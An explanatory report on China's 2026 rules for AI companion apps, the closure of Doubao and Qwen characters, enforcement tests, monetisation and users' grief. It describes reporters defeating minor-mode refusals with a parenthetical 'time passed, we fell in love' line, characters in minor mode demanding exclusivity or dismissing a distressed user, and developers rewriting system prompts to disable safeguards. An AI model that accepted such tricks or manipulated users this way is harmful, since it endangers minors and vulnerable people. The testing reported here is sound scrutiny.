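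Some users offered to pay. Lv reports that others argued the companies could have required real-name verification if they were worried about children. Payment would have helped cover the running costs, and identity checks would have helped the companies comply with the ban on virtual partners for minors. But neither would have protected the companies from the rule on emotional dependence, which covers adults, or reduced the number of characters they had to supervise.

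ByteDance had an easier way out because it already owned Maoxiang. He Qianggao, a lawyer, told the Economic Observer that putting a general assistant and a companion service in one app means applying two sets of legal standards within one risk-control system. He called physical separation "the cleanest solution at present". With a separate app, ByteDance can add age checks and time reminders for companion users without imposing them on people who use Doubao for other tasks, and Doubao can stay open if Maoxiang gets into trouble.

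That argument is strong for ByteDance but doesn't explain why Alibaba and Tencent removed their characters, since neither offered users a comparable replacement. They may have valued the feature less. The most convincing explanation for all three removals is that the characters brought in little money and, under the Measures, keeping them put a much more valuable general chatbot at risk.

### How many relationships ended?

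Headlines have put the number of lost relationships anywhere from thousands to millions. Just Security, for example, wrote that "millions of users had built relationships with" the services that Doubao and Qwen closed, but gave no count of those users. Its figures for March 2026, roughly 345 million monthly users for Doubao and 166 million for Qwen, are totals for the whole apps, including people who never spoke to a character.

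The only published count of characters, the 8 million on Doubao, dates from 2024. Doubao has since grown nearly 15-fold, but there is no reason to think that people who joined later made characters at the same rate as earlier users.

The number of people involved could also be lower or higher than the number of characters. Sixth Tone notes that some users had made several. If users who made characters had made ten each on average, 8 million characters would mean 800,000 such users. But thousands of people might talk to one popular character that someone else had made and shared.

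Many characters were probably never companions. Some were tutors or writing aids, and users abandon some of the characters they make. The entrepreneur who closed his company had offered tens of thousands of characters, mostly to users overseas, and found that each user wanted to keep talking to only two or three. Many opened one character after another and typed a sentence or two, or nothing. Even among the people who came for role-play or comfort, at most about 30 percent returned the next day. Doubao's users may have been more loyal, but his experience suggests that not every character should be counted as a relationship.

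The Economic Observer cites estimates that two dedicated companion apps, Xingye and Maoxiang, averaged 301,000 and 257,000 daily users in May 2026. Their monthly totals were in the millions, so most of their monthly users did not open them every day. If Doubao's characters followed roughly the same pattern, far fewer people would have talked to one daily than had ever tried one.

Still, the total could be large. Doubao and Qwen together had about 549 million monthly users in May, with people who used both apps counted twice. If one in 550 of those users had a lasting attachment to a character, about a million relationships ended in July. No published survey shows whether the real share was higher or lower.

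The companies therefore almost certainly closed millions of characters, and very likely millions of people had tried one. A million or more lost relationships is plausible, but this is a guess. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could settle the question by publishing how many people had talked to the same character for, say, 30 days or more before it closed.

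## The companion apps that stayed open, and how the rules are enforced

Most of China's best-known companion apps stayed open after July 15, and many people who had lost characters on Doubao or Qwen looked for new ones there. These apps had been in trouble since 2023, nearly always over sexual content rather than emotional dependence.

### Sexual content before the Measures

In April 2023 MiniMax withdrew Glow, an earlier companion app, from several app stores because of pornographic content. Sixth Tone reports that its product manager told Chinese media that 80 percent of users had suggestive or explicit conversations with the companions they made. Even if that figure was a guess, banning a few users wouldn't solve the problem.

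In June 2025 the Shanghai branch of the CAC summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, another companion app, over vulgar content that harmed minors. At the time, the branch was running a wider clean-up of AI products. According to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025), platforms removed about 2,700 noncompliant "agents" and more than 820,000 posts in roughly seven weeks.

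The developers of Alien Chat went to prison. According to the Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), the trial court found that two men surnamed Liu and Chen, with others, connected their companion app to a foreign language model in 2023. They rewrote the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message, so that the model would keep producing obscene text. The court also found that they ranked the most popular characters and rewarded their writers. Police detained the two in April 2024, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). By then the app had 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan.

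Police examiners took a random sample of 150 paying users and read 12,495 passages of their chats. Of the 150 users, 141 had sexual exchanges that the examiners classed as obscene, but these made up only 3,618 of the passages, about 29 percent. The sample excluded the 92,000 users who never paid, so it doesn't show how they used the app.

In September 2025 the court sentenced one developer to four years and the other to 18 months for making obscene material for profit. Both appealed. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the appeal court adjourned in January 2026 to wait for expert opinions on the technology. The appeal court held a second hearing in May. On December 3 it widened the offense to making and spreading obscene material but left both sentences unchanged. The Beijing News describes the ruling as final.

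The harder legal question in such cases is who "makes" a text that a model writes in a private chat at the user's request. Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) describes how a court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, answered it in a similar case. Six people led by a former game-company programmer had disabled a model's safety limits and sold sexual chats and pictures. They argued that the users had picked the characters and typed the commands. The court ruled that the six were the makers because they controlled the output, since users could act only within the framework they had built. Each was sentenced to more than three years, though the group had taken in only about 170,000 yuan.

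In both cases the developers had deliberately broken the model's safeguards, so the rulings don't obviously threaten a company that tries to block explicit chat and sometimes fails. The courts applied criminal law, not the Measures, which cap fines at 200,000 yuan. A manager who compares the two will probably worry far more about sexual content than about emotional dependence.

### Six apps in July

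Reporters who opened the main companion apps around July 15 found very different arrangements.

| App | Adults | Under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| Maoxiang | No compulsory identity check | A minor mode |
| Xingye | No compulsory identity check | A minor mode that asks for a guardian's details and closes from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. |
| Zhumengdao | Identity check | A minor mode with time limits |
| MoMood | Name, ID number and emergency contact | Guardian's details, then only English practice or emotional guidance |
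| EVE | Identity check at login | No access |
| EchoMe | Missing from app stores | Missing from app stores |

The strictest apps included two that had been offline or in trouble that spring. MoMood suspended its whole service on May 21 and had returned by mid-July with the checks listed in the table. EchoMe disappeared after Southern Metropolis Daily tested several companion apps in late April and early May. Its reporters could skip the "youth mode" with one tap and found many half-dressed women among the ready-made characters. One character told them it was never too early to start dating, even in middle school. On May 28 the internet regulator in Yuhang, a district of Hangzhou, told the paper it had pressed EchoMe's owner to withdraw the app and fix it. The owner promised identity checks for adults, but EchoMe had still not returned on July 21.

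EVE accepts only adults. (It is not X Eva, a Xiaoice companion app that closed in November 2025.) Once EVE has classed a user as a minor, the user can hardly change the classification, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026). This stops a teenager from trying again with a different birthday, but it would also lock out an adult wrongly classed as a minor. Article 14 entitles users to an appeal.

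Zhumengdao, under pressure after its summons, now requires adults to verify their identity. On July 13 it also promised to set hours for minors, restrict their spending, and review characters' names, pictures and backstories, including those of characters already online, Southern Metropolis Daily reported. When a reporter testing ten apps typed that she was a 12-year-old student, Zhumengdao interrupted the chat and asked for identification. None of the other nine apps did.

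Xingye had started earlier. Press reports collected in the OECD's *AI Companion Apps Face Regulatory Crackdown and User Backlash* describe a mass removal of characters in November 2025, a month before the draft Measures. Xingye also raised its characters' ages to at least 25. In July its minor mode offered only a few characters, including a study challenge set in a library. But the app still let people in without checking their identity, so a 15-year-old who said nothing about her age could use the adult version.

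Maoxiang, ByteDance's app, mattered most to people leaving Doubao because ByteDance had sent them there. It also relied on a pop-up suggesting minor mode. The two apps with the largest followings had weaker age checks than several small ones. A large app would lose more users by making the check compulsory, which may be why neither did.

### Finding a boyfriend in minor mode

Southern Metropolis Daily tested the minor modes of ten apps for *AI拟人化新规前夜，实测十款应用未成年人模式，仍默许亲密交互* (2026). It published the results on July 14, the day before the Measures took effect, so nothing its reporters saw breached them yet. Only Zhumengdao and talkmaker had a way to verify age, and Pengpeng did not require an account.

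The reporters then asked characters in minor mode to become their relatives or partners. Three apps refused to provide a mother or father, but a Maoxiang character called "007" agreed to be "Dad" and told the reporter to confide only in him from then on. On at least five apps, including Zhumengdao, characters immediately agreed to be a big brother or sister and kept talking as family members.

Requests for a boyfriend or girlfriend met more resistance. Several characters replied that the user was too young or that they hardly knew each other. The reporters got around this by adding a line in parentheses saying that time had passed and the two had fallen in love. Users of role-play apps write stage directions this way, and the model treats them as facts about the story. Characters on Youguang, PinkTalk and Yuni Neko then carried on as lovers. The apps' makers had apparently set them up to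 refuse a direct request but not to track how the relationship developed.

Zhumengdao gave both the best and the worst responses. It was the only app that displayed a crisis hotline when a reporter expressed extreme distress. But in minor mode, its "praise simulator" character hesitated, then agreed to be the reporter's partner and demanded a promise never to fall for anyone else. When the reporter asked it to chat all night without mentioning sleep, it agreed on the condition that the reporter tell everyone they were a couple.

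Tests like these show what an app can do when a determined adult pushes it. They don't show how often children try the parentheses trick, and a language model may answer the same request differently the next day. But the failures were too widespread to be chance, and some persisted once the Measures applied. A month after July 15, *初中生4个账号养“恋人”，情绪搭子“降智”像在收割，实测AI情感陪伴App* (2026), published by 羊城派, a Guangzhou newspaper's news app, covered eight companion apps without naming them. Six let users dismiss minor mode with a tap, and the other two required an ID number but no face scan. In one app's minor mode, a character in a story about a "genius inventor" half-resisted a reporter's advances and then called him "husband", which is hard to reconcile with Article 14.

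羊城派 also interviewed Zhou Qi, a pupil in her last year of middle school who had used one app for two years and nine months. She had four accounts. When the app required identification, she entered the ID numbers of her father, mother and sister. Her adult accounts showed her romances and had no time limit, and during the holidays she spent at least five hours a day on them without her parents knowing.

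Identity checks also don't change which characters an app offers. After July 15, Southern Metropolis Daily returned several times to Miaowu Xiaoshouji ("Meow Phone"), an app it had tested in the spring. The owner had added an identity check, but the public characters still included a 16-year-old girl and many characters with bared chests, and one plot was about dating one's younger sister. Adults who pass the check can legally access this material only if the Measures' ban on pornography doesn't cover it, and sexual material about a 16-year-old would be difficult to defend under any rule.

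### Labels in pale gray

As the Measures took effect, Beijing Daily tested whether companion apps met a simpler duty, telling users they are talking to AI. Its reporters opened dozens of characters and found the notice in small gray-white type over the character's portrait, where it was hard to see. Once a chat began, they saw no other reminder. Jiang Han, a researcher at the Pangoal think tank, accused some platforms of making the labels faint on purpose to keep users. He may be right, but a designer concerned only with the portrait could have done the same by accident. Either way, regulators could fix this more easily than the other problems in the tests, by setting a minimum size and contrast.

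The reporters also found many characters listed under "romance" who were the user's brother, guardian or other family member. Tens of thousands of people had connected to some of them. The stories often cast the user as weak, passive and ignored. The Measures do not forbid such plots for adults as long as they aren't pornographic, but apps without compulsory age checks cannot ensure that only adults read them. When the reporters called Xingye's number for reporting harmful content, they got a recorded message that the line was out of service.

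### Four yuan for a secret

After about ten exchanges with a new character on Xingye, the Beijing Daily reporters saw a "system update". The character's files now contained new secrets, and the app suggested checking whether they were about the user. Reading the secrets cost 400 diamonds in the app's currency, worth 4 yuan (about 60 cents).

Other items had their own prices:

- a new outfit for the character: 99 diamonds
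- the record of a confession of love: 200 diamonds
- a memory from the same day in an earlier year: 350 diamonds
- the character's current status, livestream, notes or secret forum account: 250 to 400 diamonds each

Buying one of everything, including the secrets, would cost roughly 20 to 26 yuan. That is not much for an adult with a job, but new secrets can appear indefinitely, and each one exploits the user's curiosity about a character they may love. The manipulation clause in Article 8 requires an unreasonable decision that harms the user, and a single 4-yuan purchase hardly qualifies. A regulator would have a stronger case against the whole series of purchases, particularly if a user had bought hundreds of secrets. Zhang Shule, an entertainment industry analyst, told the paper that regulators should treat these characters like video games. He would allow subscriptions at a stated price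 and suspend the free-to-start, pay-to-unlock model where it pushes people hard to spend.

Children see the same offers. In the minor mode where the inventor's friend said "husband", 羊城派 counted three prompts to spend virtual coins in 11 exchanges, including one to view a card for 3.5 yuan. The Measures let guardians limit a child's spending, but guardians can only do this if they know about the app.

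Some apps charge for the conversation too. 羊城派 tried one that sold a "heart-flutter mode" with more romantic tension, free for five messages a day and about 0.02 yuan each after that. An evening of 1,000 messages, which is how Zhou describes her longer chats, would cost about 20 yuan. Users of several apps complained that the free characters had become dull and evasive, and accused the companies of doing this to sell the better modes. Safety filters could also make the characters dull and evasive. Zhu Keli, the institute founder, blames both the new rules and a business model that gave away costly conversations to attract users. The Measures can't be the only cause, because Zhou noticed the decline in the second half of 2025. An outsider could test the companies' motives by sending identical messages to the free and paid modes and comparing the replies.

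The Beijing News counted 344 complaints about AI characters on a consumer complaints site as of July 15. One came from a self-described minor who had paid for a companion and then received repeated pop-ups requiring changes to its persona, during what the app called a "compliance adjustment". The ban for minors probably required some such change, but it doesn't explain why the app gave no notice or why, according to the complaint, it had no customer service the user could ask for a refund.

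MiniMax earns little from its companion apps, Xingye and Talkie. According to its prospectus, as reported by Beijing Daily, the two apps had 1.39 million paying users in the first nine months of 2025 and took in $7.56 million from purchases and subscriptions. If that counts everyone who paid during the period, the average payer spent about $5.40, less than the price of ten of Xingye's 4-yuan secrets. The apps' total revenue was $18.75 million, 35.1 percent of the company's, and the remaining $11 million presumably came mostly from advertising. The figures do not separate China from the rest of the world, so Xingye's own revenue is unknown.

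That leaves a company little money for human reviewers and a strong temptation to charge its most attached users more. The entrepreneur who told the Economic Observer about closing his companion company in 2025 had about 100,000 monthly users overseas. Their subscriptions covered his advertising but not his staff or development costs.

### Official action, and the missing fines

Shanghai, where MiniMax and Zhumengdao's owner are based, ran another clean-up before the Measures took effect. From May 13 to June 26, the city's regulator had 17 large platforms remove or block more than 4.87 million pieces of illegal AI content and close over 18,000 accounts, according to MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* (2026). The 14,000 "agents" that Shanghai removed appear to come from the same drive. That is five times as many as in the spring of 2025, over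 about the same number of weeks. Regulators may have become stricter, or there may have been more characters to remove. The number removed is small compared with the 8 million that Doubao alone had in 2024.

On July 20 the CAC announced a four-month national campaign to protect minors online. According to Southern Metropolis Daily, the first phase's targets included AI software whose characters produce suggestive or vulgar content. In the second phase, officials were to check how apps verify users entering and leaving minor mode, and whether the mode contains features that encourage tipping or other compulsive use. They would also inspect the children's sections of app stores. Reporters had already found similar faults. The campaign should have ended around November 20, but no results for companion apps have come to light.

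By early December 2026, no company was known to have paid a fine under the Measures, though a local regulator could have imposed a small penalty that no newspaper reported. Early fines were unlikely because regulators normally give a warning and a deadline first.

The clearest interventions against particular companion apps in 2026 were the withdrawal of EchoMe and the suspension of MoMood. Both happened in May, before the Measures applied. Southern Metropolis Daily credits its own investigation, and the district regulator confirmed that it acted against EchoMe after seeing the report. Such enforcement can be quick, but it depends on which apps a reporter happens to download. A yearly review of safety assessments should be more even-handed, but a review on paper would not reveal that a character in minor mode agrees to be a boyfriend if the user adds parentheses.

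In late July, a commentary in the state-run magazine *Liaowang* urged some platforms to clean up faster and called for clearer rules on paid features.

### Where did Doubao's users go?

Users called switching to another app "moving house". In the days around July 15 they compared apps online, asked how to carry a character's personality across, and traded advice on getting past the new app's restrictions. Beijing Daily found that Maoxiang, Xingye, Zhumengdao and Yuni Neko were the most discussed destinations, and that rival companies were buying advertisements to attract the newcomers. Sixth Tone reported that several apps had seen an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and had begun to require identification.

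People certainly moved, but none of these reports includes a number. The last public figures for the two largest destinations are from before the closures. The OECD's collection lists 6.64 million monthly users for Xingye and 5.37 million for Maoxiang in December 2024, and Maoxiang had an estimated 257,000 daily users in May 2026. If just one in a thousand of Doubao's 382 million monthly users had moved to Maoxiang and opened it daily, its daily audience would have more than doubled. App-tracking firms could easily detect a change of that size, so their figures for July and August would do much to show how many people moved.

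It is also unclear whether users ended up on less safe apps. Those who chose Maoxiang stayed with ByteDance, one of the most closely watched companies in China. Zhumengdao had also drawn regulators' attention, and its age check was stricter than Maoxiang's. There is more reason to worry about apps such as Yuni Neko, whose characters agreed in minor mode to talk until dawn and to become a child's lover. When a reporter expressed extreme distress, the Yuni Neko character offered no help and wondered whether the user was saying it to make him panic.

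Without results from the same tests on Doubao's and Qwen's characters before they closed, nobody can say that Doubao would have done better. ByteDance did have more to lose from a scandal than a small developer, which could abandon its app and relaunch it under another name. Some Chinese developers already work this way abroad, according to the Economic Observer, running many near-identical companion apps because repackaging an app costs so little.

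## Users who lost their companions

Li Linlin, 24, cried for days after she lost her AI boyfriend in July 2026. They had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years, and she told the Associated Press that she never got to say goodbye. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she told Fu. ByteDance gave 12 days' notice and Alibaba at least six, so she may have missed the announcement.

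Other users spent those days counting down to the closure. Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old student in Shanxi province, had exchanged 280,000 messages with her Doubao boyfriend since May 2025, about 650 a day. According to The Star's *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken* (2026), she said the notice was "like being told the date of my lover's death" and that she had felt she couldn't go on living. The Measures require companies to intervene when a user's life is clearly in danger, but a company that has closed its characters no longer receives the messages that could show this.

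Bagel Su, a 21-year-old student, cried every day for a week, according to an interview with the technology site Rest of World that is retold in *Epidemi af hjertesorg rammer Kina* (Madsen, 2026). She said nobody could replace her boyfriend, but she would try to move on because he had told her in their last conversation that he wanted that for her. A postgraduate in Kunming, surnamed Li, spent the final day going over old memories with Scaramouche, a companion based on a character from the video game Genshin Impact. She told him it was not the end and that she would find him again. (She is probably not Li Linlin, who had no farewell.) Sixth Tone reports that she then searched other platforms for traces of him and was disappointed each time.

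Just Security describes Rednote users mourning the loss of characters that they had modeled on late relatives or partners and had trained for years to talk like them. The Star reports that some users had uploaded recordings of the dead person's voice. Neither article includes interviews with any of these users, so it is unclear how many there were or whether the closure felt to them like losing the person again.

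Just Security also found relief among some parents who had worried about how much their small children used AI companions, though again it gives no names or numbers. The Information's *Crackdown on AI Lovers Ignites Heartbreak in China* (2026) quotes An Xu, a 15-year-old in Shanghai who spoke under a pseudonym. She saw her Doubao companion as family, "even as a lover", and expected to feel much worse without him. Even if ByteDance had kept its characters, Article 14 would have stopped it from offering her a virtual lover. Supporters of the ban could cite her attachment as a reason for it, and opponents could cite her loneliness. Her account doesn't show how she felt afterward.

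### What the relationships were like

The most detailed study of everyday life with a Chinese AI boyfriend predates the closures. Lai and Cheon interviewed 15 women and one gay man, aged 19 to 38, between January and May 2025. All had used the AI boyfriend on Soul for at least three weeks in a row. The researchers also analyzed 56 posts on the character's public profile, and Lai kept a diary of about 30 entries while chatting with it herself.

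Users liked that their companions were always available. A 24-year-old said that if she messaged hers at two in the morning, he replied at once and she felt that somebody had acknowledged her emotions. One woman used hers to practice dating. Another, whose mother had died by suicide, could keep talking to hers about her grief after her friends could no longer cope with it.

The same women also had many complaints. The companion called one of them "baby" from the start, although she had expected them to grow close slowly. When another told him to slow down, he asked why her husband shouldn't express intimacy. Lai and Cheon call this "fast-food intimacy" and contrast it with *hanxu*, a Chinese ideal of reserve under which people earn closeness gradually. Soul also displayed a relationship progress bar that users could pay to fill faster. He once addressed a user by a stranger's name, and he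 could forget the conversation when a user switched from text to voice.

Users coped by repeating themselves, rewording messages that the app's filters had blocked, and expecting less of their companions. Some raised their expectations of men instead. One said that if she couldn't find someone like her companion, she might rather not date at all.

An offer to start again in another app can seem insulting, partly because a user may have spent two years correcting a character. The Soul study can't show how people react to losing that work, because nobody in it had lost the character. Soul's boyfriend character was also ready-made, while Doubao's users had often designed their own and may have been more attached to them, or at least less annoyed by them.

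### Farewells and protests

After the notices came out, many users posted farewells on Chinese social media. One woman in Tianjin wrote a memorial to her "AI husband" of two years, who used to tell her she had worked hard that day. She wrote that she knew he was not real, but that "a string of code" had given her the greatest emotional support, as quoted in *China wrestling with AI limits as tech gets more human-like* (2026).

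Others tried to get their characters back. Fu reports that some uninstalled the apps in protest, and that a social media campaign urged people to call the authorities and the companies. A woman surnamed Chen, who had based her character on an ex-boyfriend, joined a group to defend users' rights. On August 1, users posted their objections together on Rednote. Tang, the Tianjin user who wrote fiction with her characters, joined in after seeing how many others had spoken up. Fu also reports that many people in China suspected the rules were partly meant to raise the birth rate.

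Much of the anger was at the companies, which could legally have kept the characters for adults. The Kunming postgraduate said she understood the business and regulatory reasons for the shutdown but not its bluntness, which she felt ignored users' emotional investment. Several users complained about the short notice.

*When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of users' reactions to these closures, says they differ from other digital shutdowns. When an online game closes, its players lose a place they shared, whereas each of these users usually lost a particular companion. The protesters could agree on reopening the feature, but each wanted a different character back, and reopening it with a new model or without the old chats would not have satisfied all of them.

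The campaign had not worked by early September, when Chen told Sixth Tone that she would gladly pay if Doubao ever reopened the feature.

### Why a rebuilt character is different

Many people tried to restore their companions themselves. Evangeline Qi, 24, worked with a technical friend to extract her boyfriend's memories and copy him to another platform. Chen moved her data to Maoxiang, then paid for another copy of her ex elsewhere, but neither felt the same. Tang gave up on Maoxiang because it had advertisements and its AI easily broke character.

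There are good technical reasons for their disappointment. A persona description only specifies what sort of character a model should play. Given the same line, such as "proud, but secretly kind", one model will play the character as prouder than another. Models also differ in reply length, which jokes they make and how readily they apologize. Even two apps from the same company can run a model with different hidden instructions and filters.

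The character description may also be out of date. Chen wrote hers in November 2025, using her ex-boyfriend's background and way of speaking, and had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with the character by July. He became more attentive than the man he was based on, and she came to value him more than her real memories of the relationship. If she typed the November description into a new app, she would get the original character rather than the one she missed.

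Saved chats can help with this, but only if the new app uses them. Suppose Yan's 280,000 messages averaged ten Chinese characters each, for a total of 2.8 million characters, or perhaps 2 million tokens. At 30 yuan per 100 million tokens, a price within the Volcano Engine source's range for text, rereading everything before each reply would cost about 0.6 yuan. At her old pace of some 325 replies a day, that would come to nearly 200 yuan a day. Developers can reduce the cost by storing some of the processing, but those offering a free app still have a strong reason to give the model a short summary and a few relevant passages instead. The summary might mention that Yan and her companion once watched fireworks together but leave out the joke they made about it for the next six months.

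Qi's friend could go further and train a model on the old conversations to imitate their style. This might reproduce his manner quite well, but it takes skill and wouldn't guarantee that the model could recall any particular evening.

Users may also lose a character's voice. If it was one of Doubao's built-in voices, another app may not offer it. Users with recordings can clone the voice in apps that allow uploads, but the pauses and intonation may still be wrong. Before the shutdown, the Kunming postgraduate took screenshots of her chats with Scaramouche. Afterward, she kept scrolling through the old records and used text-to-speech to save his voice.

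Technical differences don't fully determine whether users accept a copy of their companion. Qi compared her situation to a long-distance relationship and said you can't suddenly break up with someone "because he forgot a few things". The Kunming postgraduate set up one similar character after another and rejected them all. Qi may have had a better copy. But she also made the comparison before she had finished the copy, and may have become less forgiving once she talked to it every day.

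### "Cyber widowhood" before the rules

In early 2026, before the Measures were final, Chinese users posted eulogies for AI partners that had turned cold after an update or vanished when a company shut down its servers. Yang reported in *‘Cyber heartbreak’ wave sweeps China social media* that users called this "cyber widowhood". The Indian broadcaster NDTV picked up the story on March 15, almost a month before the five government bodies issued the rules.

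Jian Lili, who runs a Chinese psychology platform, thought the demand was much older than the technology. She mentioned *otome* games, in which women romance fictional men, and services that rented out virtual boyfriends and girlfriends ten years earlier. A user may find an AI companion harder to replace than these, because its replies are addressed to her alone and draw on her history, while a rented boyfriend worked for many customers and a game character says much the same lines to every player.

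These posts also show that companions would still have been at risk if the Measures had been repealed, because a company can change its model to save money or go out of business. Lumi Yu, a 21-year-old student, decided after the July closures not to become emotionally invested in any AI tool again, because platforms can always change or get into trouble with regulators. She planned to take up hobbies instead, and said the withdrawal was too painful to repeat.

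### Replika and Soulmate

Researchers first studied this kind of loss in users of Replika, an American app whose maker abruptly removed erotic role-play in February 2023. Users kept their accounts and companions, but the companions now refused advances they had welcomed the week before. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treats this as a natural experiment because the company imposed the change on users. It proposes that users mourn when they see a break in the companion's identity, so that it seems to be someone else even though the app still works.

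The researchers compared Reddit posts from before and after Replika's update, and compared the reaction with the response to OpenAI's later switch to GPT-5. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that both updates angered people, but Replika's users expressed more sadness, used more language that suggested poor mental health, and more often described the persona as completely gone. In both groups, users who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show poor mental health and to long for the old version.

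The comparison is useful because it separates a companion app from a general assistant that some people used as a companion. Its weakness, a common one in Reddit data, is that the people posting after an upsetting change may not be the ones who posted before it, since some will have joined the discussion only because they were upset.

In another study, the same team asked Replika users how they would feel about losing their companion, a pet, or a favorite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. Users expected to be about as disappointed by the other losses as by losing the companion, but they expected to mourn the companion less than a pet and more than any of the other things. This is the best evidence that users mean more than annoyance when they talk about grief. However, the study measured what people expected to feel, and people tend to overestimate how long a loss will hurt.

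The 2023 closure of Soulmate, another companion app, was more like what happened on Doubao, because the characters disappeared entirely. A study of its users, cited in *When AI Companions Disappear*, found that they understood the loss as a deletion, a departure or a death. How a user understands the loss could affect what she does next. Someone who thinks her companion has departed has a reason to look for him in another app, as the Kunming postgraduate did, while someone who thinks he has died may hold a funeral and stop looking.

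### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Users who had treated GPT-4o as a friend, partner or therapist protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI temporarily restored the old model for paying users. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end developers' access to GPT-4o that February.

ChatGPT's users kept the app but lost the model, which was nearly the reverse of moving a character from Doubao to a new app. For some of them, that ended the relationship. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui" (quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, 2026). Other users in that study credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

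*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) looked at comments in Japanese and English just after the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5. One Japanese user had cried all morning over a lost "friend of my heart". Others complained that GPT-5 reasoned badly, or wanted a choice of models, so not every angry comment was an expression of grief.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts the movement's posts by theme, and its percentages imply that about 57,000 posts could be classified. Of these, 8,548, or 14.9 percent, were mainly about users' own experiences with GPT-4o. Nearly 8,800 dealt with OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, 6,262 with collective action, and 5,566 with users' rights and AI governance. People also complained about the notice period and the lack of a good replacement, as Doubao's users did a few months later. Because one person can write hundreds of posts, these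 counts don't show how many people raised each concern.

Users often called the newer models cold or soulless. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this claim with a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models and, as its title indicates, did not find a difference in empathy. If so, a replacement can be as kind as the old companion and still feel unfamiliar, perhaps because users were used to the old one's way of being kind. A Doubao user might have the same experience with a good character on Maoxiang.

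### How deep the grief goes, and how long it lasts

These studies support the claim that some users truly grieve, and that those who think of the companion as a partner or a person grieve most. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which analyzed discussions in five Reddit communities for companion users, found the same link between intense grief and seeing the companion as human. It also found that people who thought the change could be reversed got stuck in cycles of trying to fix the companion, while those who ended the relationship themselves felt more closure. The first pattern fits Chen and the Kunming postgraduate well. The second doesn't prove that a planned goodbye would have helped them, because people who choose to leave are usually more ready to.

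According to the same study, no major platform had designed a way for these relationships to end. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who researches AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters. She thinks users can recover only when others acknowledge their distress. That may be too strong, since many people get over losses that nobody noticed. Still, a farewell period would cost a company little.

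There is much less evidence on how long the distress lasts. None of these studies is known to have followed the same people for months after a loss. The #keep4o protests went on into 2026, but a movement can last long after many of its members have lost interest. In China, the distress lasted more than a week for at least a few people. Li Linlin still missed her boyfriend when the Associated Press published her story, 26 days after the Measures took effect, and the Kunming postgraduate's story appeared after seven weeks.

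Press interviews can't show how common this grief was, because reporters looked for people who were grieving. Users who switched to another app without distress were unlikely to appear in the coverage. A Tencent Research Institute survey cited by The Star found that about 23 percent of young internet users relied on AI regularly or habitually, but that figure doesn't measure emotional attachment to a chatbot. The interviews also can't show how companions affected users' lives, which would require a comparison with similar people who never had one.

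These reporters also interviewed a narrow group of grieving users. All were women or girls, and none whose age was reported was over 24. That may be partly because of who uses AI boyfriends, and partly because so much of the mourning took place on Rednote, where most users are women. An elderly widower who talked to an AI copy of his late wife probably would not have posted about it there.

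## The claim that the rules serve the birth rate or social control

Song Wenxin, the designer in Chengdu, told Fu that the government bans apps "getting women too engaged to give birth in real life". Song does not want children. Other critics see the Measures as political control over what people say in private. Officials give neither reason and instead cite dependence, addiction and safety.

### Who says it is about births

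Several foreign news outlets made Song's argument in July. ThePrint's *China has banned AI companions. Will it help boost fertility rates?* (2026) reported that Beijing wants people to stop dating machines and start having babies. Both this article and Compton's *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens* (2026) took the claim from the Wall Street Journal, so they count as one source.

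The best-informed person in that coverage is Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the Carnegie analysis of the draft. He told the Journal that regulators fear a serious attachment to a chatbot could make people dependent on it and remove them from "the marriage market". He follows Chinese AI policy closely, so his view deserves some weight, but ThePrint does not name or quote any official who said this. In February, Singer and Sheehan had explained the draft as a response to addiction and suicide, without mentioning births. Sheehan may have learned more by July, or a reporter may simply have asked him about marriage.

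UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, goes further and describes China's fix for its shrinking population as "No more AI relationships". This misdescribes the rules, which allow adults to have AI partners.

A more careful case starts with the women who have AI boyfriends. The Star's *Women are falling in love with AI. It’s a problem for Beijing* (2026), a republished New York Times story, describes Phoebe Zhang, a 21-year-old student with two of them. She has never been on a date with a person, and now wonders how she ever could. If many women feel as she does, AI boyfriends could delay some marriages. Hong Shen, who studies AI users at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Times that the government's "obsession with low birthrates" may be contributing to a wider rethinking of AI. The same government limited most couples to one child until 2016, so people in China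 have good reason to believe it would interfere in their love lives.

### Births, marriages and subsidies

Chinese officials have reason to worry about the birth rate. The country's population fell in 2025 for the fourth year in a row, to 1.405 billion, according to The News International's *China targets AI companion chatbots as birth rates crisis deepens* (2026). The National Bureau of Statistics counted 7.92 million births that year, down from 9.54 million in 2024. Couples registered 6.1 million marriages in 2024, a fifth fewer than the year before, and about 6.8 million in 2025, when the government began letting them register anywhere in the country. Officials watch marriages as well as births because few children in China are born outside marriage.

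Most of the government's remedies involve money. Since 2025 parents have been able to claim 3,600 yuan (about $530) a year for each child under three, and public kindergartens have stopped charging tuition for the final year. DW's *中国拟于2026年起实现生娃“零自付”* (2025) reported a plan to end out-of-pocket costs for childbirth from 2026. In January 2026 the government also ended a tax exemption for condoms and other contraceptives.

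Some lawmakers think money is not enough. *National lawmakers* (Li, 2026) reports that three female deputies to the national legislature called for better women's healthcare, workplace rights and social support.

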